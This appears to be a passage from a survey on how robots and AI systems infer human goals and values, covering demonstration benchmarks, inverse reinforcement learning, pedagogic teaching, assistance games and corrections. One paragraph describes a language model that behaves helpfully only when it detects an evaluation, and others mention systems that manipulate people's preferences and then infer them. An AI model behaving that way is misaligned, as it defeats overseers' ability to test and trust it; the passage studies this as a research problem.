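| Tasks in training | Successes on new tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| 30 | 1 of 200 | 0.5% |
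| 45 | 23 of 200 | 11.5% |

Folding a box accounted for 19 of the 23 successes. RoboDemo folded it in nine of ten trials at the first level and all ten at the fourth, but never at the second or third. If it had inferred the purpose of folding the box, a new position would probably not have stopped it completely when a functional substitute did not. It seems more likely that RoboDemo learned a movement that happened to work in two of the four scenes.

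Zero-WAM, which had extensive earlier training on paired human videos and robot recordings, had a 22% success rate on the same new tasks. Most of its successes also came from folding the box, which it did in 80% of trials.

RoboDemo's own comparisons also suggest that its high scores on familiar tasks depend little on inferring a goal from the person in the video. After training on 15 tasks, the basic system succeeded in 62.0% of trials without a demonstration. Adding the reference memory raised this to 71.5%, and combining it with a separate memory of the robot's progress raised it to 89.5%. The system also receives an instruction in words, so the video isn't its only source of information about the task.

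In another version, the researchers replaced the human video with a robot video from the training set. Software chose the robot video by comparing the instruction and starting scene with those of earlier recordings. This version succeeded in 90.0% of trials, so RoboDemo didn't need to watch a person on familiar tasks. The scores are good evidence that tracking progress helps a robot carry out a task it has practised.

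### When the robot knows the goal and still fails

A low score can be just as misleading about inference. In the Imitator Game, the large language-based models received written descriptions of each task's purpose as well as its steps, and a person checked every description. π0.5 therefore had the purpose in writing when it failed at nearly all the new tasks on the real robot. It may have been unable to connect the description to the objects in front of it, or to produce the right movements. Zhou and colleagues report that its arms jittered and its grippers closed too early or not at all.

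The other models had similar trouble. They grasped a mug but didn't lift it high enough to hang on a rack, or failed to hold a thin spoon. At the fourth level, robots sometimes picked up a remote control and then put it in the wrong place or let go before reaching the substitute container. Letting go early could be bad timing. Putting it in the wrong place could mean that the robot hadn't recognised what the substitute was for, or that it had misjudged a distance.

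Perception alone can have a large effect on a robot's success. In one of the household tasks Ma and colleagues ran on a real humanoid robot, RoboDemo put pens, tea bags and toy cars into a rack in 90% of trials. When they changed the lighting, success fell to 46%. The goal was the same, so the drop can't be a failure to infer a new goal.

### One approved substitute

Each task in the Imitator Game has one substitution at each level. This gives the models equal amounts of training at every level, but leaves it unclear whether they could handle a different substitute. A robot that has practised replacing a teapot with a tap may have learned only to make a certain movement when the video shows a teapot and the scene contains a tap, so it might fail with a jug.

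The benchmark's designers also had to decide what the demonstrator wanted. In one example, a person makes tea with a tea bag, and the robot, which has matcha powder instead of a tea bag, is supposed to mix the powder into a drink. That is sensible if the person wanted any hot drink, but someone who wanted that particular tea might prefer the robot to stop and ask. The people who judged the real robot could have accepted another reasonable response, but the simulation's software is programmed to accept only the result its designers specified.

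### Controls that would separate the explanations

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models used the demonstration by showing them a video of the wrong task while leaving the simulated scene unchanged. The success rate of ACT, which plans movements in short batches, fell from 81% to 31% when the video showed a similar task and to 30% when it showed an unrelated one. For another model, Diffusion Policy, the rate fell from 67% to 3% with the similar task and to zero with the unrelated one.

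The video clearly mattered, but ACT still did the original task in almost a third of trials after seeing an unrelated video, presumably because the objects in the scene indicated which task to do. The drop doesn't show that the models inferred a goal. They had practised all five tasks, so the video may have worked as a label for the one to perform.

A stronger test would use one scene that allows two goals, and two videos with almost the same movements. In one video, a woman pours water from a bottle into a cup and stops when the cup is full, with water left in the bottle. In the other, she keeps pouring until the bottle is empty, although the cup has overflowed. The robot's scene has a tap, an empty cup, a full bottle and a sink. After the first video, the robot should fill the cup from the tap or the bottle. After the second, it should empty the bottle, preferably into the sink. A robot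 that relied on the scene alone would do the same thing both times.

The robot should have practised using the tap, the bottle and the sink separately, but never in response to these videos. Researchers should vary the substitutes so that the robot can't rely on one familiar pairing, and repeat the trials with the goal stated in words instead of shown. If the robot fails even when told the goal, it has a problem other than inferring the goal from the video. If it succeeds when told the goal but fails with the video, and has shown that it can recognise the objects and movements in the video, the problem is probably inference.

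Researchers could make a test of goal inference harder by showing the robot a video in which a woman tries to fill a cup and misses. Toddlers often complete an action that an adult has tried and failed to do. If a robot did the same with a new object, it couldn't have copied the result from the video, because the video never shows the cup being filled.

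## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

When a woman picks coffee over tea, her immediate goal is clear enough. A household robot that will work for her for years also needs to know how much she prefers coffee, what she would give up to have it, and whether she would rather skip the third cup and sleep well. In value learning, an artificial system learns what people want instead of being given a fixed objective, and the most obvious evidence of what people want is what they do.

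### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward function from somebody's behaviour.

The usual model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for what each action leads to. It also has a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a course of action is

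R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes it as a search for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats other behaviour by the widest margin. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed for mistakes by using a noisy model of choice, similar to the one with a rationality parameter in inverse planning. A single bad choice then counts against a reward function without ruling it out. But if someone keeps making the same mistake, the method will tend to treat it as something she wants.

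*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate an expert only needs a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but learning what a person values requires the reward function that correctly describes those values.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. If nothing is worth anything to a person, all her options are equally good, so whatever she does is optimal. Other changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each, are harmless because they leave her preferences in the same order.

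A less obvious change is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The woman now gains 4.5 for entering the kitchen, loses 0.5 for each step she stays there and loses 5 for leaving. If she enters, stays for one step and leaves, the discounted total is 4.5 − 0.45 − 4.05 = 0. It is zero however long she stays, so the change never gives her a reason to act differently. An observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she gets a small thrill from walking into kitchens.

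A person may choose coffee over tea because she prefers coffee, or because she believes the tea is stale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists have the same problem, because choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. Researchers can sometimes treat the rewards as known and infer the beliefs, for instance when a player is serving and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing.

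Watching somebody in more situations reduces this ambiguity. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer who saw an optimal agent in every possible environment could work out its rewards, apart from their scale and an added constant. But people aren't optimal, which creates another ambiguity that observing them in more situations may not remove.

### Coffee, tea and habit

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together. Suppose the woman always picks coffee over tea.

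| Account | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes coffee and chooses well | 1 | 0 | She takes the option with more reward | Coffee |
| She likes tea and chooses badly | 0 | 1 | She takes the option with less reward | Tea |
| She acts from habit and wants neither | 0 | 0 | She takes coffee whatever the rewards are | It makes no difference |

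All three accounts predict her choices perfectly. So does a fourth, in which she gets a reward for doing exactly what she does at each moment. A helper who believed this fourth account would preserve all her spills and wrong turns.

The second account sounds absurd, but further observation can't refute it. Suppose coffee becomes very expensive and she switches to tea. On the first account, coffee isn't worth that much to her. On the second, she likes spending money, so the expensive coffee is the better option, and she takes the tea because she always chooses the worse one. Asking her doesn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour. If she says she likes coffee, she may dislike it and want people to know that, but say the opposite because she always acts against her own goals.

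For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour, so every reward function is compatible with everything a person does. This holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that no description of what is the case can establish what ought to be.

They also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much value could be lost because of this ambiguity. Whatever a machine does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that it can't rule out.

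### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule would select the right account of a person. They measured an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

An account that predicts all of the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces what she does. The habit account is close to the shortest possible because it adds only a brief statement to that program, saying that she wants nothing.

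A reasonable account of a person's values has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in getting it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how much this bias affected each purchase.

Suppose, with made-up lengths, that the habit account takes 1,010 bits to describe and the reasonable one takes 1,050. If each extra bit halves an account's prior probability, the habit account is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. More observations would never change these odds, because both accounts predict every observation equally well.

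Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the habit account is close to the shortest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the reasonable account is longer. In support, they cite evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

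The tea account doesn't depend on this conjecture. You can turn the coffee account into the tea account by putting one minus sign in front of the rewards and another in front of the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what somebody wants from its exact opposite.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Most methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming a particular model of how people turn rewards into choices. No such model is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred rewards.

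Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless if the observer has unlimited data. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they then examined how large a mistake an error can cause. The table gives their results for the noisy model.

| What the model gets wrong | What the observer can be sure of learning |
|---|---|
| How reliably the person picks her better options | How she ranks all courses of action |
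| The pattern of her mistakes, if she still picks the best option most often | Which courses of action are best for her |
| Her discount factor, even slightly | Very little in the worst case |
| What each action leads to, even slightly | Very little in the worst case |

The rationality parameter doesn't matter here because changing it only rescales the rewards. It mattered in the lamp example because the observer had seen only one or two actions and had to choose between fixed goals. The second row covers people who slip occasionally, but not someone who puts off an important task on most days, because her most frequent choice isn't the best one.

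A small error in the assumed discount factor can matter because large costs and benefits may almost cancel out. Suppose digging a flower bed costs a woman 100 units of reward, and the flowers will give her 103 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the flowers are worth 100.9 to her now, so she digs. An observer who assumes 0.99 could explain her digging with flowers that give her only 101.5, since 0.99 × 101.5 is about 100.5. But at her real discount factor those flowers would be worth 99.5 now, so a robot that had learned this reward would advise her not to dig.

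Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to a completely wrong reward function. Under the noisy model, a woman who slightly prefers coffee might choose it 50.25% of the time, and one who slightly prefers tea might choose coffee 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse them. The mistake would hardly matter to either woman, but Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores the strength of a preference. A nearly even split could also come from somebody who cares a great deal but chooses almost at random, and for her the mistake would be serious.

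These worst cases show that some reward functions would badly mislead the observer, but not that most people have them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still included.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find a bad worst case, but to construct it they have to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally. They then prove that, under certain assumptions,

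expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person.

The error in the model is the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities of her actions, measured by the KL divergence. The constant c is larger when a small change in the assumed reward clearly changes how well it explains her behaviour. If c is very small, we learn little from the bound.

The bound holds only if behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never cause someone who prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but many of the biases they simulated seemed to satisfy it.

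Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a system to imitate the players, then treated it as the true model of a human player. As they changed the observer's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, the observer's estimate of what the players wanted steadily improved.

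The players' goal could be described by a single number, the position of the landing pad. The proof also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result is reassuring for a designer who already knows almost everything about the reward, but much less so for one who wants a robot to learn a person's values in general. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which treats the two problems together, concludes that neither will fully disappear, except possibly in very narrow domains.

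### When biases help

Perfectly rational choices do not always show how strong a person's preferences are. Someone who always takes the better option will pick coffee over tea every time, whether she slightly prefers it or loves it. Under the noisy model with β at 1, a person would pick coffee 73% of the time if it were worth 1 unit more to her than tea and 95% of the time if it were worth 3 units more, so how often she mistakenly picks tea reveals how strong her preference is.

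Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that systematic biases can also make a person's behaviour more informative about their preferences. In one of their examples, a rational driver merges behind another car whether or not she likes to drive fast, so her behaviour doesn't reveal that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't.

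In one study, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality acted in small random environments, and an observer who knew the exact bias had to work out which of 64 reward functions each person had. With enough behaviour to observe, seven of the eight biases were more informative than perfect rationality when set to their best strength, but many other strengths made inference worse.

To infer a person's values from their behaviour, the observer needs to know how the person is biased. When it wrongly treated a biased person's mistakes as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Chan and colleagues report that knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, was better than assuming the mistakes were random.

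### Learning the biases

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a machine might try to learn them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A machine that assumed she overvalued short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft to give her more writing to do.

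The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, linking rewards to behaviour. Because of the coffee-and-tea problem, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that her planning is close to optimal, or that the machine knows her rewards in some tasks and can learn her biases from those tasks.

Learning the person's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned only approximately, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. This is partly due to the networks available in 2019, and a better planner could change the result.

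Obtaining the known rewards is a harder problem. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because an experimenter has to infer a real person's rewards before recording them, and can make the same mistakes as the machine. Researchers can set a known reward by paying volunteers to win a game, but people may have different biases when they choose a career. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which also discusses learning from cases with known rewards, states that methods using behaviour alone inevitably depend on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

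The person being observed may also still be learning to act well. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer such a learner's rewards. They consider learners whose average losses shrink towards zero and learners whose behaviour gradually approaches the noisy model. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

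### Assumptions that observers share

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably.

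The principle of rational action that psychologists attribute to infants is a good candidate. It rules out the account in which the woman wants tea and always fails to get it, and also the habit account, which gives her no goal that the action could serve. But it doesn't rule out the account in which she wants to do exactly what she does, because no other action would achieve that more efficiently. To reject that account, the observer also needs a prior about what people are likely to want.

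The assumption that people act efficiently is also too strict for adults with biases. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming instead that people make rational use of limited time and thought. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The limited-planner model rests on this assumption, and it lets an observer recognise an agent's goal even after the agent has made that goal impossible to reach. The assumption also gives an observer a reason to reject the tea account, since reliably finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best.

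Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It rules out many explanations of a person's behaviour, but an observer still has to decide how much thinking the person was able to do. Someone who misses a deadline for a paper might have planned too little or cared too little about the paper.

### Language models on both sides

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so they could supply some of these assumptions. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write reward functions as code and improve them until they explain an expert's demonstrations. They report accurate rewards on simulated movement, simple instruction-following and Android phone tasks. A person can usefully check the code and reject a reward that makes no sense, but this check depends on her own assumptions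 about what makes sense.

Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer language models' own goals. Many models have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgements of answers to train a reward function, then use that function to train the model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that inverse reinforcement learning could help reconstruct the objectives implicit in that feedback, which are otherwise hard to see.

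Inferring a model's values from its behaviour is much harder if the model can recognise a test. Suppose one model always tries to be helpful, while another is helpful only when it detects an evaluation. If the second detects every test, the two give the same answers on tests, so no score will distinguish them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual conditions for identifying rewards no longer hold when a system responds to being evaluated and the evaluation is finite.

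Looking inside the system may help where behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and bets against Bob, even though he is acting very confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her bet is the same either way, but examining her decision procedure would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. This only works if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is harder to establish in a brain or a neural network than in labelled code.

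### Fetching the coffee without wanting it

A robot that learns that the woman values coffee should bring her some, so it needs a reward that refers to *her* having the coffee. If it adopted her reward function unchanged, it might be rewarded for holding a coffee itself, and keep the last cup. Adopting the reward makes sense when a robot learns to park from a skilled driver, because both want the car in the space.

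Even then, the goal she has at four in the afternoon may conflict with what she thinks is good for her. Suppose she decides each morning to stop at two cups, and then pours a third. An observer can conclude that she really wants the third cup and didn't mean the decision, or that the third cup is a lapse. Shah and colleagues describe a similar reversal with money. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them take the $100 immediately instead of waiting another day for the $110. An observer can't tell from their choices which preference should count.

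*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered over different timescales and argues that interaction partly creates them. A robot that learns from a few weeks of behaviour may miss longer-term commitments. It can also change the preferences it is trying to measure. If it offers someone coffee every afternoon, she may get into the habit of accepting, and the robot will then have evidence that she likes an afternoon coffee.

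Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about manipulative advertising, where a system persuades people to buy a product and then infers that they like it. They propose that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. The definition is sensible, but to apply it the machine must already know her reward function.

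### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that searching for a person's reward function is the wrong goal. A preference is only a ranking of options and doesn't include the reasons for it. If the woman drinks coffee for the taste, she may be happy with decaffeinated coffee when the ordinary kind runs out. If she drinks it to stay awake, she would rather have tea. A robot that knows only how she ranks ordinary coffee and tea can't tell whether to bring her decaffeinated coffee or tea.

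They also argue that some values have no common scale. In their example, somebody choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. A reward function must give each option a number, so one option always scores higher or the two are exactly equal. Promises are also hard to represent, because a reward that depends only on the present state leaves out what somebody promised last week, unless the designer includes the promise in the state.

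They suggest an alternative model of how people decide, in which a person first judges the options by separate values, then weighs those values against each other where she can, and then chooses. On this view, people construct their preferences from their reasons, often while deciding.

They propose that a general assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects. Such an assistant might bring the third coffee and mention that she had planned to stop at two, but it wouldn't hide the jar. This partly avoids the problem of inferring values from behaviour, because people choose the normative assumptions openly when they agree on the standards.

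But people will disagree about the standards, and some will have more say than others in setting them. The assistant still has to work out what the woman wants this afternoon, too. That is much easier than learning all her values, because there are few likely answers and a mistake is easy to correct. The assistant can also ask her, if it assumes that she knows what she wants and will answer honestly.

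## Demonstrators who teach and learners who ask

Methods for inferring rewards usually assume that a person does her task as if nobody were watching. If she knows that a robot is learning from her, she may do the task differently to make her goal clearer. She may also explain what she wants, stop the robot when it goes wrong, or answer its questions.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a woman cross a park. If the grass is forbidden, she keeps to the pavement. If the grass is allowed and she only wants to get across, she is equally likely to take either route. But if she also wants to teach the robot that the grass is allowed, she will walk on it, because only that can show the robot the rule. Milli and Dragan call a person literal if she simply pursues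 her objective, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to teach the robot that objective.

### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model teaching in three steps. They start with the noisy model of choice from inverse planning, which gives the probability that someone who is only doing a task would take each path. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the path to the reward function. Finally, the teacher anticipates this inference and favours paths that would lead the observer to the right answer:

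P_showing(path | reward) ∝ P_observing(reward | path)^α

The number α (alpha) represents how strongly she favours informative paths. At α = 0 she picks at random, and at very large values she always picks the clearest path.

Suppose the observer in the park initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. Seeing the woman on the grass makes it certain that the grass is allowed. Seeing her on the pavement lowers that probability to 1/3, because she would take the pavement half the time if the grass were allowed and always if it were forbidden. When the grass is allowed, a teacher with α = 1 therefore walks on it with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and a teacher with α = 2 does so with probability 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9.

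Ho and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online. In the first experiment, they told 59 people which of three places on a grid held a reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. People with a partner more often chose a route that ruled out the other goals, an average of 1.82 times per goal compared with 1.05 for those without. If the goal was up and to the right, for example, they tended to go up first, because going right would also have suited a goal in the lower right corner. They made their paths clearer than they needed to, since arriving at the goal would have been enough to identify it.

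In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of orange, purple and blue tiles. Each colour could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which made eight possible sets of rules. Everyone knew the rules and earned points for their own path. Half of them also expected to earn whatever a partner won by applying the lesson to a new grid.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. Demonstrators revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people only doing the task. They won as many points, because extra steps didn't lose them any. Repeating a step in a real kitchen takes time, so people would probably do it less there.

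A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm assumes that people are only doing a task, yet it recovered the rules better from the paths of people who were showing it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, also gave new human participants what appear to be the same demonstrations and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high if the demonstrator had been showing the task. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the demonstrators did, although the theory of natural pedagogy gives the learner's expectation of being taught a larger role in infancy.

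### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching and learning as parts of one problem, which it models as a game played by a person and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), which stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

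The robot's objective is always to get the person what she wants, so it has no reason to seek coffee for itself. Because they share a reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody wrote those aims into the game.

In this game, performing the task as well as possible isn't always the best way to demonstrate it. In the paper's example, a woman first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, and the robot assumes that she will make whatever is worth most to her at that moment.

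| What she makes | Worth of her two items | What the robot then makes | Worth of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is worth more in itself, but it leads the robot to overestimate how much she prefers staples. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work, even if the robot doesn't know she is teaching. She should do this whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

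Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The robot did better after demonstrations from a simulated teacher that also visited other rewarding places. These teachers knew exactly how the robot learned, but real people usually don't.

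Calculating the best joint strategy is also intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing, as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes. Early work used around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses approximate methods in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so a large number of possible goals no longer rules out the approach. But in the ideal solution the two players agree on their strategies before the person learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her part of the strategy.

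### When the person isn't teaching

A learner that assumes it is being taught can infer too much from ordinary behaviour. The table shows what the robot in the park would conclude after seeing the woman take the pavement once.

| What the robot assumes | Chance she takes the pavement if the grass is allowed | Robot's probability that the grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| She is just crossing the park | 0.50 | 0.33 |
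| She is teaching, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| She is teaching, α = 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| She always gives the clearest demonstration | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot is certain that the grass is forbidden. But if she was only crossing the park, she could easily have taken the pavement for no reason, and the robot would then never walk on grass it was free to use.

The opposite mistake is to treat a teacher as someone who is just acting. Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot share the same payoff, this mistake is never worse than treating someone who is just acting as a teacher. By their definition of a teacher, a robot that assumes people are just acting does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who really is just acting. With someone who is just acting, that robot does at least as well as one that assumes she is teaching, because a robot does best when its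 assumption about the person is right.

They then tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from Ho's coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to work out which of the eight sets of rules applied. As the proof predicts, assuming a lesson when people were only doing the task was worse than assuming they were only doing the task when they were teaching. But the robot that assumed a lesson was slightly less accurate than the other robot even with people who had been asked to teach, although this difference wasn't statistically reliable.

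One reason may be that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of doing. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This can't be the full explanation, because a robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help either. A model can be more accurate overall because it better predicts actions that already reveal the goal, even if it is worse at predicting the ambiguous actions from which the robot has to infer the goal.

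These results come from one grid and one model of teaching, so a better model might still be worth using. Ho's human observers gained a little from knowing they were watching a lesson. For now, it seems safer to encourage people to teach and have the robot interpret their demonstrations literally, since a literal learner also benefits from good teaching. People can also learn to teach better. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, gave novices guidance on demonstrating a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. Robot learning improved by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices hadn't practised teaching.

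### Instructions combined with actions

A few words can rule out goals that many demonstrations leave open. Suppose a person guides a robot arm around a laptop while it carries a mug of coffee. She may want the mug away from the laptop or closer to herself, or she may just like curved paths. If she says "Stay away", she hasn't named what to avoid, but the robot can combine her words with the movement to infer that she probably means the laptop.

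*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to combine instructions with demonstrations. The model receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same points, and suggests a clearer instruction that would explain why the paths differ. This relies on the principle of rational action, by assuming that the demonstrator had a reason for taking a detour. The language model then marks which details of the scene matter. During training, the system penalises any reward function whose output changes when an irrelevant detail changes.

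In simulation, an earlier method that also used instructions needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the new system. The language model recovered the intended instruction from an ambiguous one in 76.4% of cases. On a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The new system's paths fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than the earlier method's.

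The experts acted out preferences the researchers had assigned them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles what people spontaneously say and do. Instructions also fail if teacher and learner perceive the scene differently. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested this with a cooperative teaching game and found that such a mismatch harmed teaching by language more than by demonstration, though demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

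### Corrections and labelled failures

When somebody grabs a robot's arm and moves it, the new path is evidence of what she wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether when she intervenes is evidence too. For example, if she wants the robot to go to a blue hole but it heads for a red one, she may step in when it turns away from the blue one.

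They used data from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. The participants made 3,585 corrections. They believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers trained one model to predict when people intervene and another to predict the goal from where a person took hold of the arm and which way she first moved it. They combined the two as follows:

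P(goal | timing, first movement) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(first movement | goal)^0.2

Combining the timing of a correction with its first movement identified the goal better than either alone when the analysis left out corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path. When it included them, first movement alone did better than the combination. In that last tenth, the person was usually grasping the arm close to the goal, so timing added little. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people generally released the arm very near the right hole. Timing is therefore useful for guessing the goal before the person has finished the correction.

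A correction also labels what the robot was doing as a failure. Such a label is less informative when more things could have caused the failure. In Ho's coloured-tile task, labelling a path over orange and purple as safe leaves two of the eight possible sets of rules. Labelling the same path as a failure leaves six, because either colour or both could be to blame. A failed path over orange alone leaves four. Labelled failures are therefore most useful when they differ from a success in only one respect.

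The label matters because a robot that mistook a failure for a good example would learn to repeat it. Toddlers get a similar label when an adult says "Woops!". But people don't label failures consistently. Wang and colleagues found in earlier work that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent, so a robot that treats every interruption as proof of a mistake would abandon some good movements.

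### Questions from the learner

The robot in the park could ask whether it may walk on the grass. It should ask if the answer is expected to save the woman more time than the question takes. Suppose the robot has seen her take the pavement and thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the grass is allowed. Crossing the grass would save her 10 seconds of waiting if it is allowed, and do harm equivalent to 30 seconds if it isn't, so without asking, the robot should keep to the pavement. A truthful answer would save her 10 seconds one time in three, or 3.3 seconds on average, so a question that takes her 5 seconds isn't worth asking for one trip. Over a hundred trips, the answer would save her more than five minutes on average, so the robot should ask.

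People don't always answer correctly. If she is wrong one time in five, a "yes" raises the probability only to 2/3. The robot should still keep to the pavement, so the question wasted her time. Two independent "yes" answers would raise the probability to 0.89, which is enough to justify crossing. But if she has misunderstood the question, asking it again will probably produce the same mistake.

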